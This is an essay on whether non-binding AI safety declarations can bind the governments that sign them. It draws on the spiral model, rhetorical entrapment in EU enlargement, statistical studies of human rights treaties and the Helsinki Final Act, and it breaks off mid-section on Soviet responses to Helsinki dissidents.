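# Whether AI safety declarations bind the governments that sign them: the spiral model of human rights change applied to Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and the UN resolutions

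## The spiral model: how cheap promises are supposed to bind governments

The spiral model of human rights change is a political science theory of how governments that abuse their citizens come to obey human rights norms. Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink set it out in 1999 in *The Power of Human Rights*, which they edited, and revised it in 2013. Much of the theory concerns the effects of insincere promises. A government under criticism signs a treaty or frees some prisoners because this looks like the easiest way to quiet its critics, who then use the concession to press for more.

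The idea matters wherever governments sign texts that no court can enforce. Since November 2023, many governments have signed declarations on the safety of artificial intelligence, starting with one at Bletchley Park in England. These declarations are soft law, meaning they set out what the signatories expect of one another but have no legal force. If they ever bind anyone, they will probably do so through a process like the one the spiral model describes.

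Guatemala shows why scholars disagree about such promises. Its security forces killed more than 100,000 people between 1966 and 1986, according to the opening chapter of the 1999 book, *The socialization of international human rights norms into domestic practices* (Risse and Sikkink, 1999). In 1982, during the killings, the government ratified a global treaty against discrimination towards women. By 1992 it had ratified all six of the main human rights treaties, but violations still reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995, according to *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005). Yet by 1997 forensic teams were digging up mass graves and truth commissions were publishing their findings. The ratifications would have looked worthless in 1995, but someone who first looked at the country in 1997 might have given them too much credit.

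*Introduction and overview* (Risse and Ropp, 2013) defines commitment as accepting a norm as valid and binding for oneself, which a state usually does by signing or ratifying a text. It defines compliance as sustained conduct that conforms to the norm. It treats the two as ends of a continuum and puts tactical concessions at the commitment end. A government makes a tactical concession to relieve criticism, but it doesn't accept the norm and expects little to follow from the concession. This fits awkwardly with the definition of commitment, because a government that signs for tactical reasons hasn't accepted the norm as binding. The spiral model rests on the hypothesis that signing can still be enough to start a government moving toward compliance.

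### The five phases

The first phase is repression. The opposition at home is too weak to challenge the government, and so little information leaves the country that the rulers hardly need to deny anything. This phase can last a long time. It ends when a transnational advocacy network (campaigners, experts, officials and international bodies in several countries who press for the same norm) gathers enough evidence to accuse the government abroad.

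The next phase is denial. The network lobbies international organisations and sympathetic democracies, and the accused government responds with outrage. It rejects both the charge and the standard behind it, usually arguing that outsiders should not interfere. Risse and Ropp still count denial as progress, because a government that argues back has begun to discuss its conduct.

If the pressure continues, the government tries to relieve it with small tactical concessions. It releases a few political prisoners, tolerates demonstrations that it would once have broken up, or signs a treaty. These gestures matter most at home, where opposition groups gain standing and room to act, and organise quickly with some protection from the network abroad. Risse and Ropp call this phase precarious because the government can respond to the new mobilisation with even more generous concessions or with unrestrained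 repression, and the model does not guarantee which it will choose.

In the fourth phase the norm gains prescriptive status, which means the government treats it as valid and writes it into law. Officials ratify the remaining treaties, set up human rights commissions and complaint procedures, and routinely use the language of rights in ordinary administration. Reaching this phase takes a change of policy or a change of regime, and in the original cases it nearly always took a change of regime. Risse and Börzel (2012), in *Human Rights*, report that improvements in authoritarian countries almost always came with regime change and democratisation, with Morocco the exception. This seriously limits what the cases can prove about signatures, because a new government may have its own reasons to respect rights that its predecessor violated.

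The last phase is rule-consistent behaviour, or compliance. Local reformers use international support to defeat the domestic opponents of the norm, good conduct becomes habitual, and the network turns its attention elsewhere. Risse and Ropp later admitted that they had underspecified this step, so the 2013 revision concentrated on how governments move from commitment to compliance. It added a list of mechanisms and the conditions under which they work.

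The evidence for the spiral model came from eleven countries. Chile, South Africa, the Philippines, Poland and Czechoslovakia served as the successes, while Guatemala, Kenya, Uganda, Morocco, Tunisia and Indonesia were the harder cases. Most of the studies covered a few core rights, chiefly freedom from extrajudicial killing, torture and arbitrary arrest. Risse and Sikkink chose these rights because they were the most widely accepted and firmly established in treaties, and reasoned that a less accepted norm was unlikely to do better. By the same reasoning, the record of these rights is an optimistic guide to how a young norm such as the safe development of AI will do.

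Some critics thought the model tacitly assumed that history moves in one direction, and others found countries that did not fit it. The objection most relevant to AI is that the 1999 version took for granted a core of democracies that obeyed the norms themselves and could teach them to everyone else, and it was little help in explaining what happens when one of those democracies broke the rules.

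### Calculation, argument and habit

Three processes move a state through the phases. Instrumental adaptation prevails early on, when a government gives critics what they want because it calculates that refusing would hurt it more, for example through lost aid. Argumentation becomes more important later, as officials have to justify themselves, listen to replies and perhaps change their minds. Habitualization comes last, when the norm is built into laws, offices and routines, and nobody has to decide each time whether to respect it.

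The three are hard to tell apart from outside. Risse and Sikkink give the example of an officer who stops ordering executions. The officer may have come to think killing is wrong, may fear a trial, or may serve a government that wants its military aid back. They concede that researchers often cannot do the precise work needed to determine which. But in many of their cases, they found leaders who seemed to care what the leaders of other countries thought of them.

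A government that signed out of self-interest can be expected to drop the promise as soon as it stops serving that interest, and the government has not yet formed habits that would prevent this. Something else has to hold it to the promise until it believes what it signed.

### Rhetorical entrapment

Promises are supposed to bind governments through rhetorical entrapment, in which a government changes its conduct because others use its earlier words against it and disowning them would be too damaging. *The Community Trap* (Schimmelfennig 2001) gives the fullest account. It assumes that governments belong to a community and broadly share its values, but follow their own interests in any particular decision.

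The process starts when a government publicly declares support for a norm, whether sincerely or for convenience. There must also be an audience that believes in the norm. Risse and Börzel note that naming and shaming can succeed if either the target government or some audience that matters to it takes the norm seriously. A critic then points out that the government's conduct contradicts its declaration. From then on, the government loses credibility by being inconsistent, and it stands to lose more with each further promise it makes to escape the criticism.

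A government under pressure to honor a norm can play it down, reinterpret it, deny that it applies to the case, or invoke another norm that the same community holds. Schimmelfennig sees two limits on these tactics. A clear and consistent standard is hard to evade, and a government that visibly uses principles only when they suit it loses the standing it was trying to protect. The first limit matters a great deal for AI declarations, because the vaguer the text is, the easier it is to evade.

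In Schimmelfennig's own case, all the governments were democratic. Around 1990 the newly democratic countries of Central and Eastern Europe asked to join the European Community. Only three of its twelve members, Britain, Denmark and Germany, favoured an early and firm commitment. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland stood to lose farm and regional subsidies, and France feared that the new members would side with Germany. The applicants could not compel the members to commit. Trade with the Community made up roughly 40 to 65 percent of most applicants' total trade, while trade with the applicants made up, on average, no more than about 5 percent of the members' external trade. As this imbalance would lead one to expect, the Community's first association agreements, concluded in December 1991, kept protection for steel, textiles and agriculture and described membership as the applicants' final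 objective but not the Community's.

The applicants could quote the Community's own promises. In its founding treaty, the six original members had called on the other peoples of Europe to join them and had given any European state the right to apply. Western leaders repeated the sentiment on ceremonial occasions throughout the Cold War, when they did not have to act on it. At Strasbourg in December 1989, they declared that they still aimed to overcome the divisions of Europe. The governments in Budapest, Prague and Warsaw now took these statements at face value, and some leaders within the Community supported them. Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, mocked leaders who made fine speeches on Sunday and on Monday opposed the trade concessions that would have helped. Margaret Thatcher told an audience in 1990 that the Community could not call these countries part of Europe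 and then keep them out of its club. Her Conservative government probably hoped that a wider Community would be a weaker one, which suggests that those who hold governments to their promises can be as calculating as the governments they criticize.

The reluctant members had no good reply. Rejecting the ideal of a united, liberal Europe would have meant disowning the basis of their own membership. They argued that the Community should deepen its institutions before it admitted new members, but Germany and the Commission had always asked for both. They could truthfully say that the applicants were not ready, but the proposal was only to promise that they could join eventually.

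So the promises accumulated. In 1991 France signed treaties with Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland that endorsed their hopes of membership, while still obstructing any official commitment by the Community. The Hungarian prime minister, József Antall, promptly announced his confidence in the French president's word. During the association talks the Commission went beyond its instructions and put a line supporting accession into the draft preamble, and no member government formally objected. At Copenhagen in June 1993, the heads of government agreed that the associated countries "shall become members of the European Union". Accession negotiations with the first five opened in March 1998, and by 2007 all ten associated countries had joined.

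The strongest evidence for entrapment is that the same governments that let the historic commitment through with hardly any debate fought hard over minor trade concessions. This suggests that their interests had not changed and that they had merely lost the ability to oppose enlargement in public. Hubert Védrine, an adviser to President Mitterrand, also wrote in a memoir that Mitterrand found it morally awkward to keep resisting. But Schimmelfennig acknowledges having no direct evidence of how the arguments affected the people who heard them. The main sign of entrapment is the governments' silence, which could have other explanations. They may have kept quiet because they expected that they would not have to pay for enlargement until years later, and he agrees that this made it easier for them to consent. Other scholars of enlargement, among them Christina Schneider and Milada Vachudova,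 doubt that governments acting only on their interests would have stopped at association.

### Silenced without being convinced

Schimmelfennig argues that shaming differs from persuasion, and Krebs and Jackson (2007), in *Twisting tongues and twisting arms*, build a general theory on that difference. They think political scientists rely too heavily on persuasion as an explanation, because nobody can observe whether a politician has changed their mind. They propose treating rhetoric as a form of coercion. A speaker wins when the opponent has no reply left that the audience would accept, even if the opponent remains unconvinced. Their extended example, chosen as a hard case for the theory, concerns military service in Israel.

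They therefore advise researchers to study what politicians say, in which setting and to whom, instead of asking what they really want. This suits the study of declarations, because the public record is available while the private motives behind a signature are usually out of reach. It also shifts attention from the signer to the audience, since the signer isn't trapped if listeners will accept "that text was never binding" as a sufficient answer.

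An explicit promise and a persistent critic are evidently not enough to guarantee entrapment. Turkey signed an association agreement in the early 1960s that held out the prospect of membership, a clause that the Central Europeans later cited with some envy. Turkish politicians have since appealed to the same European norms, but Turkey is still outside the Union. *The EU's Rhetorical Entrapment in Enlargement Reconsidered* (2012) examines why these appeals did not work.

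Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024), in *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, tested whether the mechanism still works on events since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Ukraine applied for EU membership five days into the invasion, became a candidate that June, and won agreement to open negotiations in December 2023, although many member governments had been cool towards enlargement. Antoaneta Dimitrova found that Ukraine's supporters, much like Hungary's and Poland's before them, argued that a country defending European values had a claim on Europe. The war on the Union's border is an obvious rival explanation for Ukraine's progress. In the same collection, Sandra Lavenex points out that European governments profess human rights norms but act quite differently towards non-European refugees. Risse worries about populist and authoritarian leaders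 who no longer feel bound to be truthful or consistent, though he adds that even they have to justify themselves to somebody.

Overall, the contributors support the theory. They also think it is most likely to succeed in cases like enlargement, because deciding who may join a community bears directly on what that community claims to be. A declaration about testing AI models doesn't settle that kind of question, so its signers will probably find it easier to evade.

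### Other readings of a signature

Three other accounts compete with entrapment, and each leads one to expect different things after the ceremony.

On the first view, a signature is an empty promise, made for appearances, that leaves a government's conduct unchanged or shields worse conduct. Sociologists call this gap between policy and practice decoupling. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argue that human rights treaties encourage it because the bodies that monitor them are weak and governments know this. Ratification can even do harm, because it gives a government legitimacy and makes it harder for others to press for more. But their statistical study also supports the other half of what they call a paradox: the same empty promises give campaigners a tool, and pressure from campaigners does improve conduct. This brings them close to the spiral model, though they disagree with it about what happens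 by default, since they think a signature that nobody uses to press the government does nothing or does harm.

The second account assumes that governments sign sincerely. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui attribute its most influential version to the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, who held that states mostly keep the treaties they join. On this view, negotiators have already written their interests into the text, bureaucratic inertia favours compliance, and governments, like people, tend to obey rules when they have no strong reason to break them. If this is right, governments should follow the text without anyone having to quote it to them. But compliance alone would not show that a promise had changed a government's conduct, because the government may have promised only what it was already doing.

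The third treats a signature as a bargain for other gains. George Downs and others in the rationalist tradition expect states to join agreements and keep them when doing so benefits them, and expect little from an agreement that nobody enforces. Andrew Moravcsik looks for the bargain in domestic politics, among the parties and interest groups that support or oppose the commitment. The gain may be aid, trade, a seat at the next meeting or a favour to a domestic lobby. Compliance then rises and falls with the gain, and reminding a government of what it signed should make no difference once the gain has gone.

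These accounts can each be true of different signers of the same text, and sometimes of one signer at different times. They differ in the sequence of events after the signing, which four questions are enough to trace.

### The four questions

A signature counts as a tactical concession only if the record shows two things. First, people whom the government had reason to heed criticized it or made demands before it signed. Second, the text required little of the government, with no deadline, penalty or change in the law. If the government itself pushed for the text, or if signing brought real and early burdens, the signature was not a tactical concession. This would not discredit the government, but would mean that any later good conduct had some other source.

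*Did anyone later quote the words against the signer?* The answer is yes only if a legislator, campaigner, company or foreign government cited a specific commitment and accused that signer of falling short of it. General complaints that a government neglects AI safety do not count, nor do articles that mention a summit as background. A no is always provisional because the search may have missed a quotation, but if the text and the government are both prominent, a long search that finds nothing is some evidence that none exists.

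*Did it answer in those terms?* It did if it claimed to have kept the promise, disputed what the promise meant, appealed to another principle in the same text, or offered to do more. Even an indignant denial counts, for the reason Risse and Ropp give. A government that dismisses the text as non-binding, or as the work of its predecessors, has not. Silence is harder to judge. The reluctant Europeans' silence meant something because they were present and could have objected to the next step, but let it pass. A ministry that ignores an open letter has conceded nothing, so its silence counts as a no.

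*Did its conduct change as a result?* This is the most demanding of the four questions. The government must have given up money, freedom of action or political support, after the challenge and in the direction of the promise. No stronger cause, such as a sanction, a subsidy, an election or a plan already under way, should also explain the change. Another signature is not enough by itself, even though a series of them led to enlargement in the European case. New laws and institutions count as a partial yes, because they correspond to prescriptive status, which Risse and Ropp class as the output side of compliance. A full yes requires the outcome, which is conduct that stays in line with the norm after the criticism has stopped.

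## What happened after states ratified human rights treaties

Governments have been ratifying the main United Nations human rights treaties since the late 1960s, so researchers have had time to study how they behaved afterward. These treaties are stronger promises than any declaration on AI because they are legally binding and each of the six core treaties has a committee to which governments must report. If these treaties made no difference to how governments behave, it would be hard to expect much from weaker promises.

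The overall picture is discouraging. By 2001 the Convention against Torture had 124 parties and the Convention on the Rights of the Child had 191. Yet Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that as the average state ratified a growing share of the available treaties, the share of states with a record of repression also grew. This doesn't prove that the treaties failed, since repression might have grown faster without them. To find out, researchers have used both country histories and statistics, and those who used histories have generally reached more hopeful conclusions.

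### The eleven countries

*The Power of Human Rights* (1999) was designed to pair successes with failures in several regions, to show what made the difference. Chile and Guatemala fit this design, as did the Philippines and Indonesia, but Poland and Czechoslovakia were both successes, and Morocco and Tunisia were both hard cases. Most of the outcomes were also known when the cases were chosen. Studies of this sort can show how a government came to respect rights, but not how often a concession leads to that result, because nobody counted the countries where governments signed and nothing followed.

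In the five successes, one government generally made the concessions and a later one complied. Ferdinand Marcos fled the Philippines in 1986, the communist governments of Poland and Czechoslovakia fell in 1989, Augusto Pinochet handed over power in Chile in 1990, and South Africa held its first election open to all races in 1994. Risse and Börzel report one exception, Morocco, where King Hassan II stayed in power. He set up a human rights council in 1990 and closed the secret prison at Tazmamart a year later.

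Defenders of the model can reply that the concessions helped to bring the other governments down, because opposition groups used the room they had gained to organise and some eventually won. This may well be right, but then the promise helped to replace the people who made it rather than bind them. Morocco is the most useful of the eleven countries for judging whether a signature can bind the government that gave it, but it is only one case.

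Change was also slow. Pinochet ruled for almost seventeen years. Guatemala's civil war went on for fourteen years after it ratified the women's convention. Risse and Ropp found that the phases grew shorter between the 1960s and the 1990s as the norms spread around the world, so countries that start later may need less time. Even so, the Bletchley declaration, which was three years old in November 2026, would be at an early stage.

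Other scholars have since applied the model to China, Egypt, Turkey and Israel. Anja Jetschke and Andrea Liese reviewed this later work for the 2013 volume. Risse and Ropp draw several difficulties from the literature, including disputes over how to measure the main variables and too little attention to cases where two norms compete. In the "Asian values" debate, for example, several Asian governments argued that the human rights agenda reflected Western priorities. Risse and Börzel, citing Jetschke and Liese, write that some governments have enough standing abroad to persuade others with such counter-arguments.

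China is the most important of the added cases. Fleay (2006), in *Human rights, transnational actors and the Chinese government*, followed its government from the campaign against "rightists" in 1957 and 1958 to the end of 2003. She concluded that the model explained many of the changes in the government's conduct and in its replies to critics, and that China had reached the phase of tactical concessions by the end of the period. China had signed the covenant on civil and political rights in 1998 but had not ratified it. Fleay also found that while the norms were influencing China, China was influencing the bodies that were supposed to enforce them. The model misses this because it only follows influence from norms to states, but a powerful government can also weaken the bodies meant to hold it to its commitments.

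### The first statistical tests

Statistical studies can include the countries where nothing changed. Linda Camp Keith published an early one in 1999, on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Keith compared 178 countries from 1976 to 1993, using four measures of how governments treated their citizens. Countries that had joined the covenant scored somewhat differently from those that had not, but the difference disappeared once Keith allowed for other causes of repression.

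In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) studied 166 nations over nearly forty years in five areas: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in politics. Hathaway examined whether countries complied with the treaties they had joined and whether they behaved better than would otherwise be expected. Countries that had ratified a treaty generally had better ratings than those that had not, though many broke their obligations. In a later essay for general readers, Hathaway wrote that torture practices were, on average, nearly the same in countries inside and outside the Convention against Torture, and listed Algeria, China, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Turkey among the parties with appalling records.

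The results were less favorable to the treaties once Hathaway controlled for wealth, war and democracy. For several treaties, ratification was associated with worse human rights practices than those conditions would predict, and Hathaway found no treaty whose ratifiers did reliably better. Among full democracies, however, ratifiers tended to have better practices.

Hathaway's explanation is that a treaty both makes law and lets a government declare its position. If other governments reward the declaration and nobody checks the government's conduct, it can get the reward without changing anything. Ratifying may even reduce the pressure on it to make more difficult changes. Hathaway allows that ratification may also gradually improve conduct, because activists can point to the commitment for years afterwards. The two effects could largely cancel out in the figures.

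Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui used data on 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They scored each state from 1, where terror reaches the whole population, to 5, where torture and political imprisonment are rare, based mainly on the US State Department's annual country reports. They then used ordered probit, a type of regression for ranked categories, to relate each state's score to the number of core treaties it had ratified, controlling for income, trade, population, level of democracy and the previous year's score.

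Each additional treaty was associated with a lower score. The coefficient of -0.069 (standard error 0.02) is easier to interpret when converted into probabilities. For an average autocracy whose citizens belonged to a middling number of international campaigning and civic organisations, the chance of falling in the middle category, widespread repression, was 28 percent with no treaties ratified and 42 percent with all six. For a comparable democracy, the figures were 18 and 30 percent. Membership of international organisations was associated with less repression. For an autocracy with no treaties, the chance of widespread repression fell from 32 percent with no memberships to 24 percent with many.

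The finding about memberships is more robust than the one about treaties. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui controlled for each year separately, the membership effect remained, but the treaty coefficient shrank by half, to -0.034, and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. They also concede that they can't tell whether ratification encouraged repression or merely failed to stop governments that were already getting worse. Their results are good evidence that ratification alone did not produce quick improvement, but much weaker evidence that it did harm.

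Risse and Börzel accept that ratification alone does not lead to compliance, and the spiral model never predicted that it would. The statistics include every ratification, even those nobody ever cited, so the average effect could be near zero even if ratification had real effects in some countries.

### Ratifiers are not a random sample

All these studies face selection bias because the states that ratify already differ from those that don't. A treaty may therefore seem to have improved or worsened a government's conduct when it changed nothing. For example, a government that has already decided to give up torture can ratify easily, and its later good conduct will then look like an effect of the treaty. Another government may ratify to quiet critics of its use of torture, and its bad record will then count against the treaty.

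Beth Simmons's 2009 book *Mobilizing for Human Rights* deals with this problem by sorting governments into three groups. Sincere ratifiers believe in the treaty and expect to keep it. Strategic ratifiers expect some advantage from joining and hope to avoid the burdens. "False negatives" believe in the treaty but stay out, perhaps because their legislature or courts stand in the way. Because strategic ratifiers make members look worse and false negatives make non-members look better, both bias a simple comparison of the two towards finding that treaties have no effect.

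Keith and Hathaway dealt with selection mainly by controlling for other causes of repression. This works only if those causes include whatever led governments to ratify, and Hathaway acknowledges that countries with worse practices may have been more inclined to join. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui controlled for each state's past conduct, and their results hardly changed when they reran their model with explanatory variables from one or more years earlier. This makes it less likely that a burst of repression was prompting ratification in the same year, but it doesn't rule out that some governments signed because they expected trouble and were planning a crackdown.

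Simmons also modelled the decision to ratify. She needed factors that affect whether a state ratifies but have no other connection with how it treats people, and used, among others, how many neighbouring countries had already ratified and how difficult the state's own ratification procedure is. If states that ratified for such incidental reasons then treat people better, the treaty is a more plausible cause. But neighbours' ratifications may have another connection with a state's conduct, because a wave of democratisation across a region might lead governments both to ratify and to stop torturing. In a later review of the field, Simmons called the methods for handling selection highly imperfect.

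### When the monitors get stricter

Apart from selection, another objection concerns how researchers measure what governments did after signing. Most of the scores come from the annual reports of the US State Department and Amnesty International. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that these reports have become stricter, with their writers looking harder for abuse, looking in more places, and counting more kinds of treatment as abuse.

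Better monitoring can hide a fall in torture. Suppose that a country's police tortured 1,000 people in 1985 and monitors found out about one case in ten, so their report described 100 cases. By 2005 the police torture 500 people, but monitors have more funding and local contacts and find out about one case in five. The report again describes 100 cases and the country gets the same score, although torture has halved. If torture had fallen only to 600, the report would have described 120 cases and the score might have worsened. A researcher could then conclude that the Convention against Torture made things worse if the country had ratified it between those years.

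Fariss counted the words on torture in the State Department's reports on Guatemala and found 329 for 1981, 562 for 1991 and 3,669 for 2001. One widely used scale rates torture there as frequent in 1981, less so in 1991, and frequent again in 2001. We cannot tell from the scores alone whether the police were torturing people more often again or the reporters had learned more. Courts' standards have changed too. In a 1999 case against France, the European Court of Human Rights said it might in future classify as torture some acts that it had previously called inhuman and degrading treatment.

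Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had anticipated part of this problem. They picked fifteen countries at random and compared the reports' sections on torture from three years before ratification of the convention, the year of ratification and about three years after. They found no systematic sign that ratifying drew extra attention. But in eleven of the fourteen countries that had ratified, the section from after ratification was longer than the one from before. Zambia's grew from 144 words to 1,566. This is consistent with reports getting longer in general, which would distort comparisons over time whether or not ratification caused it.

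To measure the drift, Fariss needed a stable baseline, so he used five records of extreme events such as genocides, mass killings and political executions. Their compilers revise old entries when historians or truth commissions find new evidence, whereas nobody revises old annual reports. He combined these records with eight sets of scores based mostly on the annual reports, and fitted two statistical models to the years 1949 to 2010. Both assume that each country has a true level of respect for rights each year, which nobody observes directly but which influences all the scores. In one model, a given level of abuse is equally likely to earn a given score in any year. In the other, that likelihood can change over time for the scores taken from reports.

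The flexible model fits the data better than the fixed one. It scores 53,706 against 55,027 on a standard measure of fit, where lower is better and a gap of ten is already substantial. In the flexible model, average conduct gets worse until the late 1970s and then improves for three decades, while in the fixed model it hardly improves.

Fariss then repeated the usual test of the Convention against Torture with both sets of estimates. Ratifiers behaved worse under the fixed standard, as in the earlier studies, but better under the changing standard. The difference between the two results is statistically significant (p below 0.004), but the evidence for the positive result is weak, since a pattern that strong would turn up by chance almost one time in ten. Fariss doesn't present it as proof that the treaty works, because governments that respect rights may be more likely to ratify. He later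 reported positive relationships for UN human rights treaties more generally in *The Changing Standard of Accountability and the Positive Relationship between Human Rights* (2017).

David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected to the correction in 2018, arguing that the model relies too heavily on mass killings. They replaced the scores for lesser abuses with random numbers and got the same upward trend. When they gave all the indicators similar weight, the improvement disappeared. Fariss replied that they had misunderstood where the standard changes, which is in how reports are written, not in how academics later score them. The dispute is partly about which abuses matter most, since mass killing could have become rarer while police beat suspects much as before.

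Chilton and Posner raise a different problem. In Fariss's data, respect for rights and the number of ratifications both rise over the decades, so researchers who use the data may credit treaties with improvements that had other causes. Fariss's correction removes a bias against treaties but risks adding one in their favour. I would not put much weight on the coefficient, whether it is positive or negative. The claim that ratification makes governments worse has lost most of its support, but there is still too little evidence that it generally makes them better.

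### Why dictatorships joined the Convention against Torture

The older figures had left a puzzle. Among dictatorships, those that tortured seemed more likely to join the convention than those that did not.

James Vreeland's 2008 answer is that allowing several political parties makes a dictatorship more likely both to torture and to join the Convention against Torture. In a dictatorship with one party or none, few people dare to defy the government, so it tortures fewer people, and nobody is in a position to demand concessions. Where a dictator tolerates several parties, more people speak out, some go further than he will accept, and torture is more common. The parties are also strong enough to demand concessions, and joining the convention is a small one. This is much like the tactical concession in the spiral model, except that the pressure comes from domestic parties and doesn't require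 a network abroad.

James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff proposed in 2011 that a dictator's signature on the UN Convention against Torture is a threat to his opponents. The convention requires its members to prosecute or extradite suspected torturers, so a dictator who joins and keeps torturing has more to fear from losing office. His opponents can infer that he will fight harder to stay, and some give up. Hollyer and Rosendorff predicted that dictators who signed would last longer and face less opposition than those who did not, and they found evidence for both. If they are right, some signatures that look like concessions weaken the people who are supposed to make use of them.

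Ratifying a human rights treaty can put a government's own leaders at legal risk. Pinochet's government in Chile ratified the Convention against Torture in 1988. In March 1999 Britain's highest court relied on the convention, and on Chile's ratification of it, to rule that he could be extradited to Spain on torture charges. The British government instead sent him home a year later because of his health.

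Fariss argues that scholars should re-examine both explanations, because they start from the old finding that ratifiers behave worse. But the drift in standards mainly distorts comparisons between years, and he agrees that the old scores are useful for comparing states in the same year. Vreeland's puzzle is partly about how dictatorships differ from one another, so part of it could remain in the new data.

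### Who improved, and by what route

Simmons's book has the most specific account of where treaties help. Simmons (2010) described it as one of the first comprehensive attempts to develop and test a theory of their effects. It identifies three ways a treaty can work within a country. The treaty can put a subject on the government's agenda that would otherwise have been ignored. Lawyers can cite it in court. And because of the treaty, people can come to believe that they have a right worth demanding and some chance of getting it, so more of them organise.

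These routes work only where people have both a reason to use the treaty and the freedom to do so. Simmons found the largest effects in countries between stable democracy and stable dictatorship. Citizens of stable democracies already had most of what the treaties promised, while those living under stable dictatorships could do little with a treaty, however much they needed it. The same reasoning would explain why Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found better conduct where citizens belonged to more international organisations. Emily Ritter, whose research Vanderbilt University summarised in *Human rights treaties benefit the world's most oppressed* (2019), also holds that a treaty works first on citizens, by changing what they expect from their government and therefore what they ask of it.

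Simmons returned to the spiral model in *From ratification to compliance* (2013), comparing its claims with a decade of quantitative research. Risse and Ropp read that research as largely supporting those claims. It does support the claims about domestic routes, since it also points to mobilisation at home. It gives less support to the idea that any repressive government, once it has made a promise, will tend to move through the model's phases.

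Researchers still disagree about which regimes respond to treaties. Hathaway found better results in full democracies, while Simmons found them in regimes between democracy and autocracy. Hill and Watson, in *Democracy and Compliance with Human Rights Treaties*, tested both expectations on the women's convention, using a new measure of women's rights, and found support for neither. The convention's effect didn't appear to depend on democracy. They think theories should pay more attention to how rights differ. A plausible difference is that a dictator can open jobs to women without endangering his position, but may believe he needs torture to keep it.

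More recent work on the same convention is fairly encouraging. Earlier researchers found that it improved women's political and social rights but not their economic rights. Gahagan, in *Breaking Barriers*, disputes the finding on economic rights. He matched countries that ratified with similar ones that did not, and compared how each group changed over time to remove the effect of fixed differences between them. Ratification reduced the legal barriers that kept women out of jobs, a change any outsider can look up, and workers then moved from the informal economy into the formal one. An earlier version, *Do Human Rights Treaties Change Economic Outcomes?*, put the fall in informal activity at up to 2.2 percent of GDP in certain regions.

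Whether outsiders can check compliance seems to matter for other promises as well. Simmons argued that governments have kept their promises on the death penalty better than on some other rights because the state itself carries out executions, so outsiders can easily see whether they have stopped. Hathaway draws a similar contrast with Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules, under which members agree not to restrict certain payments abroad. Information about who complies is readily available, and Simmons found that accepting the article changed how governments behaved. Torture is harder to check because it happens in police cells and the people who order it have reason to hide it.

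## Two cases of governments held to their words: the Helsinki Final Act and Britain's cluster munitions policy

Two cases show the steps between a government's promise and a change in its conduct, which ratification statistics leave out. The Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act, which had no legal force, and then faced citizens who quoted it. Britain gave up cluster munitions that its own negotiators had been trying to keep.

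### What Moscow wanted and what it signed

Thirty-five governments, including those of the United States and Canada, took part in the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which opened in July 1973 and ended in Helsinki on 1 August 1975. The conference was a Soviet idea. According to Badalassi and Snyder's *The CSCE and the End of the Cold War*, Moscow hoped to keep Europe's political map unchanged and so retain its hold over the eastern half. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, thought that the inviolability of frontiers could decide war and peace, but did not consider foreign newspapers or visits to sick relatives key questions between states.

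The Western Europeans agreed to attend only if the agenda also covered human rights, culture, information and contacts between people. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, told the French president that he favoured wider contacts but would refuse anything intended to shake the Soviet system.

Soviet negotiators nevertheless conceded a good deal. The CSCE's *Final Act* (1975) contains ten principles. Moscow cared about the third, which makes frontiers inviolable, and the sixth, which forbids intervention in other states' internal affairs. But in the seventh, governments promise to respect human rights and act in conformity with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and they confirm "the right of the individual to know and act upon his rights". All ten principles carry equal weight, so a government could not easily accept the one on borders and disregard the one on rights. A separate group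 of provisions, which diplomats called the third basket, covers practical matters such as reuniting families, marriages between citizens of different countries and working conditions for journalists.

Two provisions near the end of the document, which looked merely administrative, required each government to publish the text and make it known as widely as possible, and set a 1977 meeting in Belgrade where representatives would discuss how everyone had carried it out. Like the AI declarations, the Final Act was soft law, and its signatories stated that it was not eligible for registration under the article of the UN Charter that covers treaties.

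Many people in the West thought Moscow had got the better of the deal. According to CEPA, a think tank, the columnist William Safire likened it to Yalta, where the wartime allies had left Eastern Europe to Stalin, and Ronald Reagan, not yet president, complained of an American "stamp of approval" for Soviet rule there. Brezhnev also thought he had won. According to the National Security Archive (2006), a research institute that publishes declassified records, he believed he had an understanding with the Americans that the Final Act meant fixed borders and non-interference.

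### Citizens quote the text

Soviet newspapers printed the Final Act, and dissidents read it. On 12 May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov gathered a few activists in Andrei Sakharov's Moscow apartment and founded the "Public Group to Promote Fulfillment of the Helsinki Accords in the USSR", known as the Moscow Helsinki Group. The full name shrewdly presented the group as helping the government do what it had just promised. The group reported on Soviet abuses to the other governments that had signed. By January 1977 activists had formed similar groups in Lithuania, Ukraine and Georgia.

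Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, complained to the party leadership that the groups were trying to cast doubt on the sincerity of Soviet efforts to carry out the Final Act. He also reported that Orlov had urged an American diplomat to have governments and heads of state use his group's information, including at Belgrade.

In October 1976, Czechoslovakia's government published the two UN human rights covenants in its official collection of laws. Charter 77 appeared the following January, initially signed by some 300 people. The signatories went through the covenants article by article (RFE/RL, *Text of Charter 77*, 1997). Article 19 of the covenant on civil and political rights guaranteed freedom of expression, but tens of thousands of people could not work in their own fields because of their opinions. The covenant on economic, social and cultural rights guaranteed education, but the authorities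 kept young people from studying because of their views or their parents'. The signatories denied being a political opposition and offered the authorities a "constructive dialogue". They noted that a conference in Belgrade would soon review what governments had done about their Helsinki obligations.

Charter 77 relied more on the covenants, which were binding treaties, than on the Final Act, though Helsinki gave the Charter's drafters a foreign audience and a date. The Czechoslovak case is therefore weaker evidence than the Soviet one of what citizens can do with soft law alone.

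### From denial to arrests

At first Soviet officials replied that their country didn't need to do anything more to carry out the human rights provisions, and they accused Western governments of abuses of their own. Jack Matlock, an American diplomat in Moscow, heard this response in November 1975.

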